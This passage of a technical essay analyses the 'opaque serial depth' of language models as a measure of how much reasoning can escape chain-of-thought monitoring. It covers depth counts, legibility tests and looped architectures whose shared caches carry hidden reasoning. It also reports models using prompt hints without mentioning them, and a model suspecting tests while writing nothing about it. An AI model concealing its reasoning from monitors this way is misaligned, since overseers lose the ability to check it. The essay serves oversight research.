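The total is 9, but this bound is very loose. The network takes one number and outputs one number, and its graph consists of straight pieces, so it is itself a function of the second permitted kind. A single gate could compute it, so its true depth is 1. A single gate of this kind can't compute large networks because they have too many inputs, but nobody knows how far their true depths are below the published bounds.

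A developer who has to show that a model is shallow can use an upper bound, since the true depth can't exceed it. But a high bound doesn't prove that a model is deep, and a model with a higher bound than another isn't necessarily deeper.

### Gemma 3 and a mixture of experts

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds for the four Gemma 3 models by hand, checking drafts that another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had produced from the published code. In Gemma 3 1B, 22 of the 26 layers attend only to the most recent 512 tokens. Each of these layers has four normalisations, which rescale the hidden state to a standard size and take 17 steps each. Attention takes 71 steps, the feed-forward network takes 28, and adding their results to the residual stream takes 2, for a total of 169 steps per layer. The other four layers attend to the whole text and take 181 steps each at the full context length. Another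 48 steps turn the input token into an embedding and the last hidden state into scores for the next token. The bound is therefore 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490 steps.

They also released a program that applies the algorithm to any network written in JAX, a Google software library. The program takes a few seconds, whereas checking a hand calculation for a new architecture can take hours.

| Model | Layers | Length of text in tokens | Depth by hand | Depth by calculator |
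|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 32,768 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 128,000 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 128,000 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 128,000 | 11,662 | 14,856 |
| Mixture-of-experts test model | 28 | 512 | not calculated | 4,096 |

The calculator's figures are about 28% higher because it follows the code literally. Suppose the code multiplies six inputs by weights, adds up the products, and then adds a constant. The calculator counts 1 step for the products, 3 for the sum and 1 for the constant. A person would notice that the constant can be included in the sum as a seventh term, which still takes 3 steps.

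The last row of the table describes a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of the many feed-forward networks, or experts, in each layer. The model has 91 billion parameters but uses only 11 billion for any one token, so its active size is similar to that of Gemma 3 12B. Its depth is 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma by the same calculator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that mixture-of-experts models are likely to have lower depth.

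The comparison is weak because the test model has 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48. This difference accounts for about two thirds of the gap, since 28 layers of Gemma would come to about 6,600 steps at the calculator's average per layer. The test model was also evaluated on only 512 tokens, but this matters less. Going to 128,000 tokens would add around 450 steps if all of its layers attend to the whole text. Some of the remaining gap may come from Gemma's extra normalisations, which add 50 steps per layer in the hand calculation and which a plain test model may not have. Experts let a designer add parameters without adding layers, but a model with experts can still have many layers.

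### Redwood Research's version

Sheffield and colleagues call their measure NLS depth, short for "Natural-Language-rooted node"-Separated depth. Natural-language-rooted nodes are the points they count as interpretable bottlenecks. Roughly, the model must first have learned to produce the outputs at these points from data that people can understand. A computation has NLS depth at most D if some admissible circuit represents it and every path of more than D steps in that circuit passes through a bottleneck.

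A gate in an admissible circuit can be any function that turns two 32-bit values into one. Sheffield and colleagues see no good reason to allow only associative operations, and they fix the number of bits because the depth could otherwise change by a constant factor. The model's weights are constants, so they can be built into the gates.

The circuit can have at most 10²⁶ gates. The limit is a fixed number because a polynomial limit only makes sense for a family of growing networks. For a single network, any number of gates is within some polynomial of the parameter count. The fixed limit is probably about a million times what current frontier models need, but it still excludes lookup tables of any interesting size. A table for every possible ten-token prompt would have about 10⁵¹ rows. Sheffield and colleagues don't expect the exact limit to matter much, because complexity theorists doubt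 that moderately larger circuits can be much shallower in general.

The definition also allows a circuit to represent a network if it adds numbers in a different order or rounds them differently, as long as the outputs stay materially the same. A shallower model trained to reach the same benchmark scores does not count as representing the network.

The measure applies to a whole deployed system, which can include several agents working together. It excludes the training process and any people or software tools the system interacts with. A model can therefore run a program as a tool, and the program can do a great deal of serial computation without increasing the model's NLS depth.

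For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximation, with each logarithm rounded up:

NLS depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Most of this comes from six long sums that each layer performs one after another. Three add up d numbers each, one to prepare the inputs to attention, one to combine its outputs, and one to lead into the feed-forward network. Another adds up the numbers inside the feed-forward network, usually 4d of them, so it takes two more steps than a sum over d. A fifth adds up the numbers in an attention head, of which there are about 128, and takes 7 steps. The last runs over the S tokens of the text. The rest of the layer takes about 8 steps, and 2 + 7 + 8 gives the 17 in the formula.

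If the 80-layer model from the first section has hidden states of 8,192 numbers and processes a million tokens, then log₂ d is 13 and log₂ S rounds up to 20. Each layer therefore takes 52 + 20 + 17 = 89 steps, and the whole network takes 7,120. Doubling the length of the text adds 80 steps and doubling the width adds 320, while doubling the number of layers adds 7,120. This helps explain why NLS depth correlates strongly with the number of layers among open models. Among open models that reason in text, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000.

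These steps are much smaller than steps of reasoning. Of the 89 steps in each layer, 81 are levels of addition. The last section described a 45-layer transformer that combines 1,000 shuffles in ten rounds. If it were as wide as this model, its NLS depth would be about 3,600. So a depth of 7,120 doesn't mean that a model can follow a plan with anywhere near 7,120 stages.

### One model, three depths

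Sheffield and colleagues also calculated the depth of Gemma 3 1B by hand. They counted 73 steps for each of the 22 layers with a short attention window, 79 for each of the other four layers, and 32 for choosing the output token, for a total of 1,954. (The approximation gives 1,976, even though Gemma does not fit all of its assumptions.) The published depth of this model is 1,954, 4,490 or 5,728, depending on who counted and which method they used.

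Part of the difference comes from how much each gate can compute. Gemma stores most intermediate results as 16-bit numbers, so two of them fit on one 32-bit wire, and the first gate in a sum can combine four numbers instead of two. A single gate can also multiply its two inputs by fixed weights, add the products and apply ReLU, which takes three steps with the gates of Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

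Most of the difference comes from normalisation, which takes up 82 of the 169 steps that the earlier calculation counts for a layer with a short window. That calculation finishes each normalisation before starting the next operation. Sheffield and colleagues start the next sum right away, work out the scaling factor in parallel, and apply it afterwards, so normalisation adds no more than ten steps per layer. The gates in the earlier definition would also allow this rearrangement. Much of the gap between 4,490 and 1,954 therefore reflects how hard each group looked for a shallow circuit, and it would shrink if someone optimised the earlier calculation.

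Depth figures are comparable only if they come from the same method, applied with similar effort. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to publish their counting method and apply it to open models too, using any rearrangement that they used to lower their own figures. It also suggests that companies state their model's depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, so that outsiders could interpret the figure without learning how the company's model works.

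OpenAI's statement about Astra falls short of this. The essay *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* took it as reassurance that Astra's hidden depth is not much larger than GPT-4's. A ratio is the right kind of figure, but OpenAI has not published the depth of the model it used for comparison, and Pachocki did not explain how OpenAI counted. For Gemma 3 1B, just switching between the two hand calculations changes the result by a factor of 2.3, more than the factor of two in the statement. This problem mostly disappears if OpenAI counted both models in the same way, but readers have to assume that it did.

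### How fast depth grows

Across open models, Sheffield and colleagues found that NLS depth rises roughly as the number of active parameters to the power 0.26, so a model with ten times as many active parameters would be about 1.8 times as deep. The Gemma 3 family fits this fairly well, even when depth is calculated by hand, the other counting method. Its hand-calculated depth grows by a factor of 2.6 from the 1B model to the 27B model, an exponent of about 0.29.

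To turn this into a forecast, they combine three assumptions:

1. Depth keeps growing roughly as the fourth root of active parameters.
2. Developers split extra training computation evenly between more parameters and more data, as a well-known 2022 study of scaling recommends. Active parameters then grow as the square root of training computation, and depth as its eighth root.
3. Training computation for frontier models keeps growing fivefold each year, as the research group Epoch AI has estimated for the past.

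The eighth root of 5 is about 1.22, so depth would grow by 22% a year and double every three to four years.

Recent open models have grown more slowly than that. Sheffield and colleagues see no significant increase in their depth over the last few years, except very recently in Kimi-K3, a Chinese model. The forecast also assumes that developers will keep choosing the same model shapes. They could build deeper networks whenever that became worthwhile, and Sheffield and colleagues think the best depth may rise somewhat faster than the trend. The trend is mainly useful as a baseline. If a company's next model were three times as deep as its last, ordinary scaling probably wouldn't explain it.

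### DeepSeek's loops

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an oddly high NLS depth, well above that of similar models. It is a large open mixture-of-experts model with 61 layers, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

An ordinary transformer has one residual stream at each position. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has four, which it mixes using a 4 × 4 table of weights computed separately for each token. Badly scaled weights could make the numbers in the streams grow from layer to layer until training became unstable, so DeepSeek wants every row and column of the table to add up to 1. The model divides each column by its sum, then each row by its sum. Fixing the rows disturbs the columns, so it does this for 20 rounds. Each round has to wait for the one before, and Sheffield and colleagues count 100 steps for all 20. The model runs the whole procedure twice in each of its 61 layers, for a total of 100 × 2 × 61 = 12,200 steps.

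These steps do almost no computation. Each loop takes in 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so training cannot adapt it for planning. One round needs about 56 additions and divisions, so all the loops together need around 140,000 operations per token. The rest of the model performs about two operations for each of the 49 billion parameters it uses per token. The loops make up most of the longest path but only about one part in 700,000 of the arithmetic. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

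The loops add far fewer than 12,200 steps to the model's depth, because each loop can run in parallel with the layer it belongs to. Both start from the same four streams, and the model adds up their results at the end, so at each point a path goes through either the loop or the layer. The longest path goes through the loops, but when Sheffield and colleagues remove them, the longest remaining path, which runs through the layers, is only 25% shorter. Since the total depth is between 12,200 and 17,000 steps, the loops add about 3,000 to 4,250.

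That leaves a depth of at least 9,150. By the approximation above, a standard transformer with 61 layers, hidden states of 7,168 numbers and a million tokens of text would have a depth of 5,429, so something besides the loops must be making DeepSeek-V4-Pro deep for its number of layers. Part of the extra depth may come from its unusual attention mechanism, which compresses groups of earlier tokens before attending to them, and part may come from the calculation of the mixing weights. This extra depth may not all be as harmless as the loops.

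The loops can be avoided or shortened. *mHC-lite* (Yang and Gao, 2026) uses the fact that any 4 × 4 table of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each add up to 1 is a weighted average of the 24 possible ways to rearrange four items. Its networks compute the 24 weights directly, which replaces the 20 rounds with a few short sums. In small language models of three sizes trained on two datasets, the prediction error was never more than 0.006 higher than with the loops, and in several cases it was lower. *Accelerating Birkhoff Projection for Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) keeps the original kind of table but computes it with Newton's method, which typically needs far fewer rounds.

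Since NLS depth refers to the shallowest circuit for a function, a faster method might lower the figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro without any change to the model, as long as the circuit gave materially the same outputs. It might not, because Yang and Gao found that 20 rounds can leave the sum of a column off by as much as 100%. A method that gets the sums exactly right could therefore produce quite different tables from the ones the model was trained with. Someone would have to run the model with the new tables to find out whether its outputs change materially.

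### Weighting steps by computation

Sheffield and colleagues consider two repairs to the measure, one of which is to use wider gates. With 256-bit wires, a gate's two inputs could hold all 16 numbers in the table, so an entire loop would count as a single step. But a learned part of the network could also fit inside such a gate and count as a single step, as long as it had few inputs and outputs. To prevent this, the weights would have to be inputs to the circuit instead of being built into the gates. Wider gates also wouldn't help with a loop that worked on a much larger table.

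The other repair is to weight each path by the amount of computation along it. Sheffield and colleagues suggest this for future work but do not give a formula. A simple version might ignore any stretch of a path that involves less than, say, a thousandth of the arithmetic in a forward pass. This would exclude DeepSeek's loops but still count the large sums in attention and the feed-forward networks.

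However, a calculation can do real serial work with little arithmetic. The number game in the first section, which halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds one, needs only an operation or two at each of its thousand steps. If a network contained a small learned loop that did work like this, a measure of opaque serial depth ought to include it, but a rule based on arithmetic alone would exclude it. DeepSeek's loops also do little arithmetic, but the stronger reason to exclude them is that they have no learned parameters, so they carry out the same fixed procedure however the developer trains the model. A weighting that took account of learned parameters would distinguish the two kinds of loop, though someone would still have to decide how many parameters are too few to matter.

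Until there is such a rule, Sheffield and colleagues propose that companies argue for exceptions case by case. A company could tell the public or an outside evaluator how much arithmetic a loop performs and how many learned parameters it uses, without revealing much else about its design. This would be easy for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and harder for Kimi-K3, whose extra depth comes from a different kind of attention. Sheffield and colleagues find that depth somewhat concerning, but probably less so than the same depth from stacking more layers. So they already judge that some steps should count less than others, though they don't assign numerical weights.

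They also propose reporting a second figure alongside depth, which is the largest amount of computation done by any group of models that interact without readable text in between. An ordinary model working through a full context and a model that feeds its hidden states back into itself would score about the same, despite their very different depths. A swarm of agents that passed hidden states to one another would score far higher than either, even if its depth were no greater than that of a single agent that fed back its own hidden states for the same length of time.

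## When does an emitted token count as visible reasoning?

All the depths in the last section assume that people can interpret the tokens a model writes, and this assumption affects the result more than any other choice in the calculation. The hand-calculated bound of Brown-Cohen and colleagues for Gemma 3 1B is 4,490 steps only because every path ends at the next token. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning that nobody can interpret, a path can run up through the network to a token, re-enter the first layer with that token, and continue this way through all 1,000. The opaque depth is then about 1,000 × 4,490, or 4.5 million steps, for the same weights and text. By comparison, the two hand-counting methods in the last section differed by a factor of only 2.3.

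### Two tests

No precise technical definition of interpretability exists, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to judge whether a point is interpretable.

One test is whether a reader can answer questions about the computation from the text alone. The tester has to know the right answers, so they set up a situation with a fact that they know but the reader doesn't. For example, they might add a hint to half of the prompts and have the reader guess from the chain of thought which prompts contained it. They could also ask which steps the model used to solve a problem, or what its final response will be like. The reader is usually another language model because people are slower.

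A wrong guess doesn't prove that the text is uninterpretable, since the text may lack the information. Stress tests reduce this problem by using tasks that the model can do well only with a chain of thought. The tester then searches for prompts that let the model succeed without the reader noticing what it is doing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which models struggled to do this, but they expect that a developer could eventually train a model to do so.

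The other test is what training optimised the text for. The argument that models use words as people do because they learned from human text is strongest when little other training has shaped the text. Reinforcement learning on hard problems weakens this argument because it rewards text that helps the model, whether or not people can follow it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think the initial training on human text (pretraining) still has a stronger effect, but that much more reinforcement learning could change this.

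Question answering measures what readers can learn from a finished model's text, but only for the questions someone thought to ask. Researchers can apply the training test before the model exists, but the result is a prediction.

### Redwood Research's conditions

Sheffield and colleagues turned the training test into a list of conditions. A point in the computation is natural-language-rooted, and so counts as a bottleneck, if it meets all of these:

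1. The model first learned to produce the outputs at this point by imitating material that people can understand. This includes code, images and audio, and also the outputs of other models that meet the conditions.
2. The outputs come only from the tokens that the model learned in this way, apart from a few markers with a defined function, such as the end of a text. A model that reasons in newly invented symbols fails.
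3. Nobody has modified the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data. Training a model to convert its hidden states into text and back again would break this condition, even if the text looked like English.
4. Training passes no gradients back through the token.

Training uses numbers called gradients to determine how to change each weight to reduce the error. It calculates them backwards through the network, starting from the error. In ordinary training, this calculation never crosses from one forward pass into an earlier one, because picking a single token is a discrete choice with no usable gradient. If a designer replaced the token with something continuous, training could adjust it in tiny ways that helped the next forward pass but meant nothing in any human language. Sheffield and colleagues think the other conditions probably rule this out already, but they list it separately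 because it seems an especially likely way for reasoning to become hard to monitor.

The conditions allow all the usual forms of later training, including reinforcement learning, penalties for long reasoning and imitation of other models. They are therefore more lenient than those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues in some cases and stricter in others.

| What the model passes to its next step | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Sheffield and colleagues |
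|---|---|---|
| Text, from a model without reasoning training | Interpretable | Counts |
| Text, from a current reasoning model | Probably still interpretable | Counts |
| Text, after far more reinforcement learning | Perhaps less interpretable | Counts |
| A blend of several likely tokens | Interpretable | Does not count |
| A hidden state (latent chain of thought) | Depends on the training | Does not count |

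The clearest disagreement is over blended tokens. In some designs, instead of picking one token, the software averages the embeddings of several likely tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and feeds the average into the first layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count this blend as visible reasoning because it still consists of tokens and the training is the same as before. Sheffield and colleagues don't, because the model never saw such averages in pretraining and they correspond to nothing in natural language. Both groups start from the same argument about human text, but for a model that reasons in 1,000 blends, the serial depth is about 1,000 times greater under Sheffield and colleagues' view.

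### Other rules, and what they would cost

Sheffield and colleagues also consider several alternatives, which could either supplement their conditions or replace some of them.

**A limit on bits** would let only a small amount of information through each bottleneck, such as one token per forward pass. As an extra condition, it would have few drawbacks. It would exclude designs that write thousands of tokens at once, including some text diffusion models, whose reasoning people may find hard to follow. As a replacement, it would remove the need to judge the training process, but it would allow a small vocabulary of invented symbols that nobody can read. It would also need a rule about caching, because otherwise one forward pass could compute and store thousands of bits, and the next few thousand passes could output them one at a time. Capping the number of bits relative to total computation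 would prevent this, but it might also exclude legitimate systems, such as robot controllers, that have to produce a lot of output quickly.

**A ban on backpropagation through tokens** would keep only the condition about gradients. It is simple, but it would let a point carry any amount of information in any form. A developer could also avoid the ban by updating the weights with a method that isn't called backpropagation. It is unclear how much designs that reason in hidden states benefit from such gradients, so the ban might not make those designs less attractive.

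**Required legibility** comes closest to what people want, but a developer couldn't know before training whether the model would meet the requirement. The requirement would also give companies a reason to train the chain of thought to look like clean English, which could make it a less accurate record of the reasoning and make the inaccuracies harder to notice. Requiring accuracy as well would lead to disputes about every model, because nobody has a training method that reliably produces it.

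**Paraphrase invariance** means that a model performs and behaves about the same when another model keeps rewriting its reasoning in different words. The rewriting is meant to remove any information that ordinary-looking text might carry without readers noticing. Paraphrase invariance also can't be checked before training. Keeping the paraphraser running after release would take a lot of computation, because each rewrite makes the stored keys and values out of date. Choosing a paraphraser is also difficult, since a weak model may miss important content and a strong one may itself be untrustworthy.

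### Does counting garbled text defeat the purpose?

Under Redwood's conditions, a chain of thought counts as visible even if reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues chose this because their measure has to work before training, when nobody can predict how readable the text will be. They also suspect that reasoning will be easier to keep legible if models stay shallow.

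A low NLS depth therefore doesn't show that anyone can follow the reasoning. If all 1,000 of Gemma's tokens were gibberish, its NLS depth would still be in the thousands, but the number of steps hidden from a monitor would be much closer to 4.5 million.

Even a little gibberish makes a large difference. Later positions can attend to any earlier token, so an opaque path can bypass the readable tokens and go from one unreadable token to the next. If 50 of the 1,000 tokens were unreadable, wherever they stood in the text, a path could pass through 51 forward passes, which comes to about 229,000 steps. (With Gemma's vocabulary, a token conveys at most 18 bits, so those 50 tokens could carry no more than 900 bits in total. The path would be long but narrow.)

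Redwood's rule still works for choosing between architectures. Gibberish in the chain of thought is at least easy to spot, and a developer can respond by changing the training. Reasoning in hidden states leaves no such visible sign, and fixing it may require a different design. But once a model exists, its NLS depth should no longer be relied on. Someone should test which parts of the text are readable and recalculate the depth with only those parts as bottlenecks, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition permits.

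### How readable the text is now

Some reasoning models already write gibberish. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tested 14 reasoning models and found that models other than Anthropic's Claude produced illegible reasoning followed by readable answers. Legibility was worse on harder questions. Accuracy fell by 53% when Jose made the models use only the legible parts, so the illegible parts seem to have helped the models reach their answers. But when Jose sampled repeatedly, legibility did not correlate with performance, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that gibberish is a more efficient way to think.

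Training can also change what the text contains while leaving it readable. The same weights write the chain of thought and the answer, so training a model to keep something out of its answers may also teach it to keep it out of its reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call this output spillover. They also worry that adjusting a model until the monitor stops flagging it may favour models that leave things out. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which models learned to write irrelevant reasoning and still gave accurate answers, so good benchmark scores don't guarantee that the text has much to do with the task.

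A text can also be grammatical and relevant but skip steps that the reader needs. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tests for this by giving much weaker models the beginning of a chain of thought and checking whether they can finish the problem. It varies how much of the text the weaker model sees and averages the model's accuracy across those amounts. The test used 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law school admission puzzles.

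More accurate models tended to write text that was less useful to the weak models, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th out of 12 for usefulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking was third in accuracy and first in usefulness, so a capable model doesn't have to be hard to follow. The correlation between the models' overall ranks is also only about −0.17. The usefulness score helped predict whether weak monitors could verify mathematical and logical reasoning, but it was less informative for reasoning that depended mostly on facts.

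### Rewriting the text

If a model uses its text the way people read it, a careful paraphrase should make no difference. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested paraphrasing and several cruder changes on nine open models. They took chains of thought that had led to correct answers, changed them partway through, and let the model that had written each one continue from there.

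The models usually recovered, even after the researchers replaced a step with an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. One model's output included a comment that the passage was about slavery and the Civil War while the problem was about a two-digit number, and then returned to the problem. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy most consistently, although accuracy stayed high in most cases.

Von Recum and colleagues explained this result without assuming that the models relied on something besides the meaning of the text. They found that the paraphrases had removed expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "let me check". In unaltered reasoning, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. After a paraphrase, the models copied the more confident style and expressed doubt in only about 8%. When the paraphrase came early, four out of five models also wrote about 60% less. Adding "Wait" after an early paraphrase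 led to a three-percentage-point increase in the share of logic problems that the models mostly got right. People understand expressions of doubt, so a model can fail a paraphrase test while relying only on what people can read.

Training a model on the paraphrases removes much of this problem by making the new style familiar. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. According to Sheffield and colleagues, Anthropic trained the base model (the version before reinforcement learning) on the finished model's reasoning, using either the original text or a paraphrase. Both resulting models solved about 86% of the mathematics problems, according to *Section 4b*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's report on the model. The readable content was evidently enough for mathematics at this level. Rare unusual behaviour might not show up in an average score, though,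 and other kinds of task might give a different result.

### Text that works and text that explains

Even when a model needs the text it writes and people can read it, the text may not explain how the model got its answer. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds and who can add only one word to a whiteboard before each reset. The person would write whatever they needed to continue, so a visitor reading the whiteboard would see the results of their thinking but little of how they reached them.

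Levy and colleagues also give the example of the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each one from those before it. To get 42, it calculates 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. The list contains everything the program needs to compute the next number, but none of these products, so a reader would have to guess the formula. A program that computed two numbers at a time and wrote down only the second would reveal even less.

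Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that a bottleneck exposes the values that pass through it and that readers have to infer the procedure that produced them. They add that language models often write out the procedure because they learned from people who explained their reasoning. The depth limit does not force them to do so, however.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured which steps in a chain of thought change the outcome. They restarted a model 50 times from each point in its reasoning and counted how often it reached its original final answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake, in sentences that look equally important on the page. The first had no effect, but the second led the model to a sign error, and the probability of reaching its final answer rose from about 52% to 94%.

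Du and colleagues found that only 1.8% of steps in their main test set shifted the probability by more than ten percentage points. The best off-the-shelf language model was poor at identifying these steps from the text, scoring about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allows. Models the team trained for the task reached about half of that maximum on reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10–20% on reasoning that ended in a right one.

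These tests mostly used reasoning from a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. The measure also leaves out steps that the model would have taken anyway. If a calculation requires an intermediate result and the model reliably works it out on every restart, writing it down doesn't change the probabilities, even though the model may be unable to finish without it. So the 1.8% doesn't estimate how much of the text is necessary. The finding is also less of a problem for a monitor that looks for signs of bad intentions than for one that tries to reconstruct why the model gave a particular answer.

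Adding hints to prompts makes it easier to see when a model's written reasoning doesn't explain its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, and found that the models often used the hints without mentioning them. Du and colleagues ran a similar test on moral judgements about everyday conflicts. Without a hint, 58% of the responses contained at least one step that changed the likely verdict. When the prompt suggested a verdict, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the suggestion 95% of the time. In most of these cases, the model was writing reasons for a verdict that was already settled.

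A model can also fail to write down a thought that matters to its overseers. In its 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text to look for signs that the model suspected a test. In scenarios that did not mention testing, the model showed such signs in 7.6% of its turns, and in most of those it wrote nothing about the apparent suspicion. Another 9.4% were ambiguous, and the tool's translations may be wrong. A depth limit would not force the model to write such a suspicion down, because suspecting a test takes very little serial computation.

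## Which architectures raise or remove the limit?

In an ordinary transformer, a hidden state from an upper layer can reach a lower layer only through a written token. Many designs allow more serial computation without passing through written tokens. Looped models run the same layers several times before each token, which lengthens this computation by a fixed factor. Other models carry hidden states from one token to the next, so the computation keeps getting longer for as long as the model writes. A small change in how a looped model stores its cache can move it from the first group to the second.

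### Looping the layers

A looped, or recurrent-depth, transformer passes its hidden states through the same block of layers several times before it emits a token. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) describe Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter example. They thought it wasteful for a model to have to reduce its internal reasoning to one word at a time, and they hoped that looping would capture kinds of thinking that are hard to put into words, such as spatial reasoning.

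Huginn has only eight layers, and it uses them like this:

1. Two layers process the tokens of the text so far.
2. Four layers form the loop, which starts from random numbers. In each round, a learned matrix combines the result of the previous round with the output of the first two layers, and the four layers then process the combination.
3. After the last round, two more layers turn the result into probabilities for the next token.

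With r loops, the longest path to a token has 2 + 4r + 2 layers, which is 132 layers for 32 loops and 260 for 64. These depths equal about 10,700 and 21,000 steps under Sheffield and colleagues' approximation. No open model that reasons in text exceeded 17,000 steps in their survey, so a small looped model can be deeper than ordinary models many times its size.

During training, the number of loops varied at random, with an average of 32, so that the model would learn to work with different numbers. Gradients passed back through only the last eight loops, to save memory. Two earlier attempts had failed. In one, the hidden states became almost identical across tokens. In the other, the model learned to ignore the result of the previous loop, so 32 loops worked no better than one.

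The successful model gained most from looping on harder tasks. It came close to its best score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with 8 loops, but kept improving with more loops on grade-school mathematics. It solved none of the mathematics problems with one loop and about 35% with 32, although it could write out its reasoning in both cases. The zero exaggerates the benefit of looping, because the model had almost never run with a single loop in training. For a fairer comparison, Geiping and colleagues trained a matching model that always went through its layers once. After 180 billion tokens of training, that model solved about 2% of the problems and the looped model about 9%.

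At many tokens, the hidden state barely changed after enough loops. Counting all 132 layers therefore overstates how much serial work the model does on easy tokens. Geiping and colleagues used this to save computation by ending the loop once another round barely changed the predicted probabilities. At some tokens, such as a number in a mathematics problem, the hidden state moved in a repeating orbit instead of settling.

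If a looped model repeats its entire stack of layers k times, Sheffield and colleagues multiply its depth by k. Two passes through 60 layers therefore count about the same as one pass through 120. But someone can run a finished looped model for more rounds just by changing a setting, whereas adding layers to a 120-layer model would require a lot more training. Whether the extra rounds would improve the looped model's performance depends on how the developer trained it.

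### Loop counts in published models

A looped model's depth depends on both the number of loops and the number of layers in each loop. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs a stack of 48 layers four times, for a total of 192, which makes it deeper than Huginn with 32 loops. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model released in July 2026, runs 22 layers twice, for a total of 44, which is fewer than many ordinary models have.

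The essay *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* includes a short history of loop counts. Its details deserve some caution, because its author had not read most of the research papers and had an AI model, Claude Fable, summarise them. According to this summary, Huginn's average of 32 loops is still the highest for a model of its size or larger. Ouro used four loops. Loopie, the largest looped model as of July 2026 with 20 billion parameters, used two. In experiments with a much smaller model, a plain looped transformer got worse somewhere between 3 and 6 loops and collapsed at 9, but a stabilised version trained successfully with up to 12.

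These numbers seem to be low in large part because extra passes take more computation. The developers of Nanbeige4.2-3B found that a third pass improved the model slightly, but not enough to justify the extra computation. The essay's author takes the trend as a reason to worry less about models with hundreds of loops, but had not seen a direct test of whether more loops would help at the scale of the largest models.

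The evidence is also mixed on whether a model can run for more loops than it did in training. Huginn still works with 64 loops, a number rarely used in its training. In the experiments with the smaller model, performance became unpredictable when the number of loops exceeded the number used in training.

### When early loops can read late ones

In a basic looped transformer, each loop has its own part of the KV cache. For example, loop 5 at one token reads only what loop 5 stored at earlier tokens. Information can pass to later loops and later tokens but never back to an earlier loop, so a model with k loops is limited to k times the ordinary depth over a whole answer.

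*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that the key-value cache grows in proportion to the number of loops, which can make a heavily looped model impractical on devices with little memory. With 32 loops, Huginn has to store keys and values for 132 layers at every token, even though it has only eight layers of weights.

Geiping and colleagues therefore tried giving the loop a fixed number of cache slots and reusing them in rotation. With 16 slots, loop 17 overwrites what loop 1 stored, loop 18 overwrites loop 2, and so on. This opens a path from later loops back to earlier ones:

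1. At token 200, the model works through loops 1 to 17. In loop 17, it stores its keys and values in the slot that loop 1 had used.
2. At token 201, loop 1 reads that slot through attention. It receives the result of 16 more loops of work than it could have read with separate caches.
3. The model continues from there through loops 2 to 17 at token 201 and overwrites the same slot for that token.
4. At token 202, loop 1 reads the new contents, and the cycle repeats.

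Each token adds 16 loops of four layers, or 64 layers, to the longest path. Over an answer of 1,000 tokens, that path grows from 132 layers to about 64,000, although no token gets more than 32 loops. The information travels in the cache, so none of it has to appear in the visible text. Geiping and colleagues noticed that sharing makes the computation deeper than the number of loops, and Sheffield and colleagues conclude that the opaque depth of this variant grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

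A smaller cache makes the path longer. With four slots, loop 29 is the last to overwrite the slot that loop 1 reads, so each token adds 28 loops, or 112 layers. Huginn did no worse with four slots on a test of conversation, scoring 5.86 compared with 5.63 for the standard version. But Nanbeige4.2-3B got worse when its two passes shared one cache, and its developers released it with separate caches.

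Two other shortcuts in the same paper need similar scrutiny. If the model stops looping early at an easy token, later tokens may need cache entries that don't exist, so they use the deepest entry available. This is harmless if, say, loop 20 reads an entry from loop 12, because information still moves upward. But if loop 1 also read the deepest entry, information could move from later loops back to earlier ones. The second shortcut starts the loop at each token from the previous token's final state instead of from random numbers. This saves one or two loops per token, but it also feeds the result of the last loop into the next token's first loop, which adds 128 layers per token when there are 32 loops.

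Huginn was not trained with any of these shortcuts, so it probably had not learned to use the long paths for reasoning, but a model trained with them could. The number of loops per token therefore limits opaque depth only if the developer also specifies which loops can read which parts of the cache.

### Layers with a running state

Recurrent neural networks were the standard way to process text before transformers. Each recurrent layer keeps a hidden state, which it updates at every token using that token and the previous state. An unread path can go up a layer or right to the next token, and each move has to wait for the one before. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore put the opaque depth of a network with L layers and T tokens at about L + T moves, each of which requires a few sums over the hidden state. For 80 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is about 1,080 moves. The depth grows with the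 length of the text, but L and T are added rather than multiplied because the path still can't go back down a layer.

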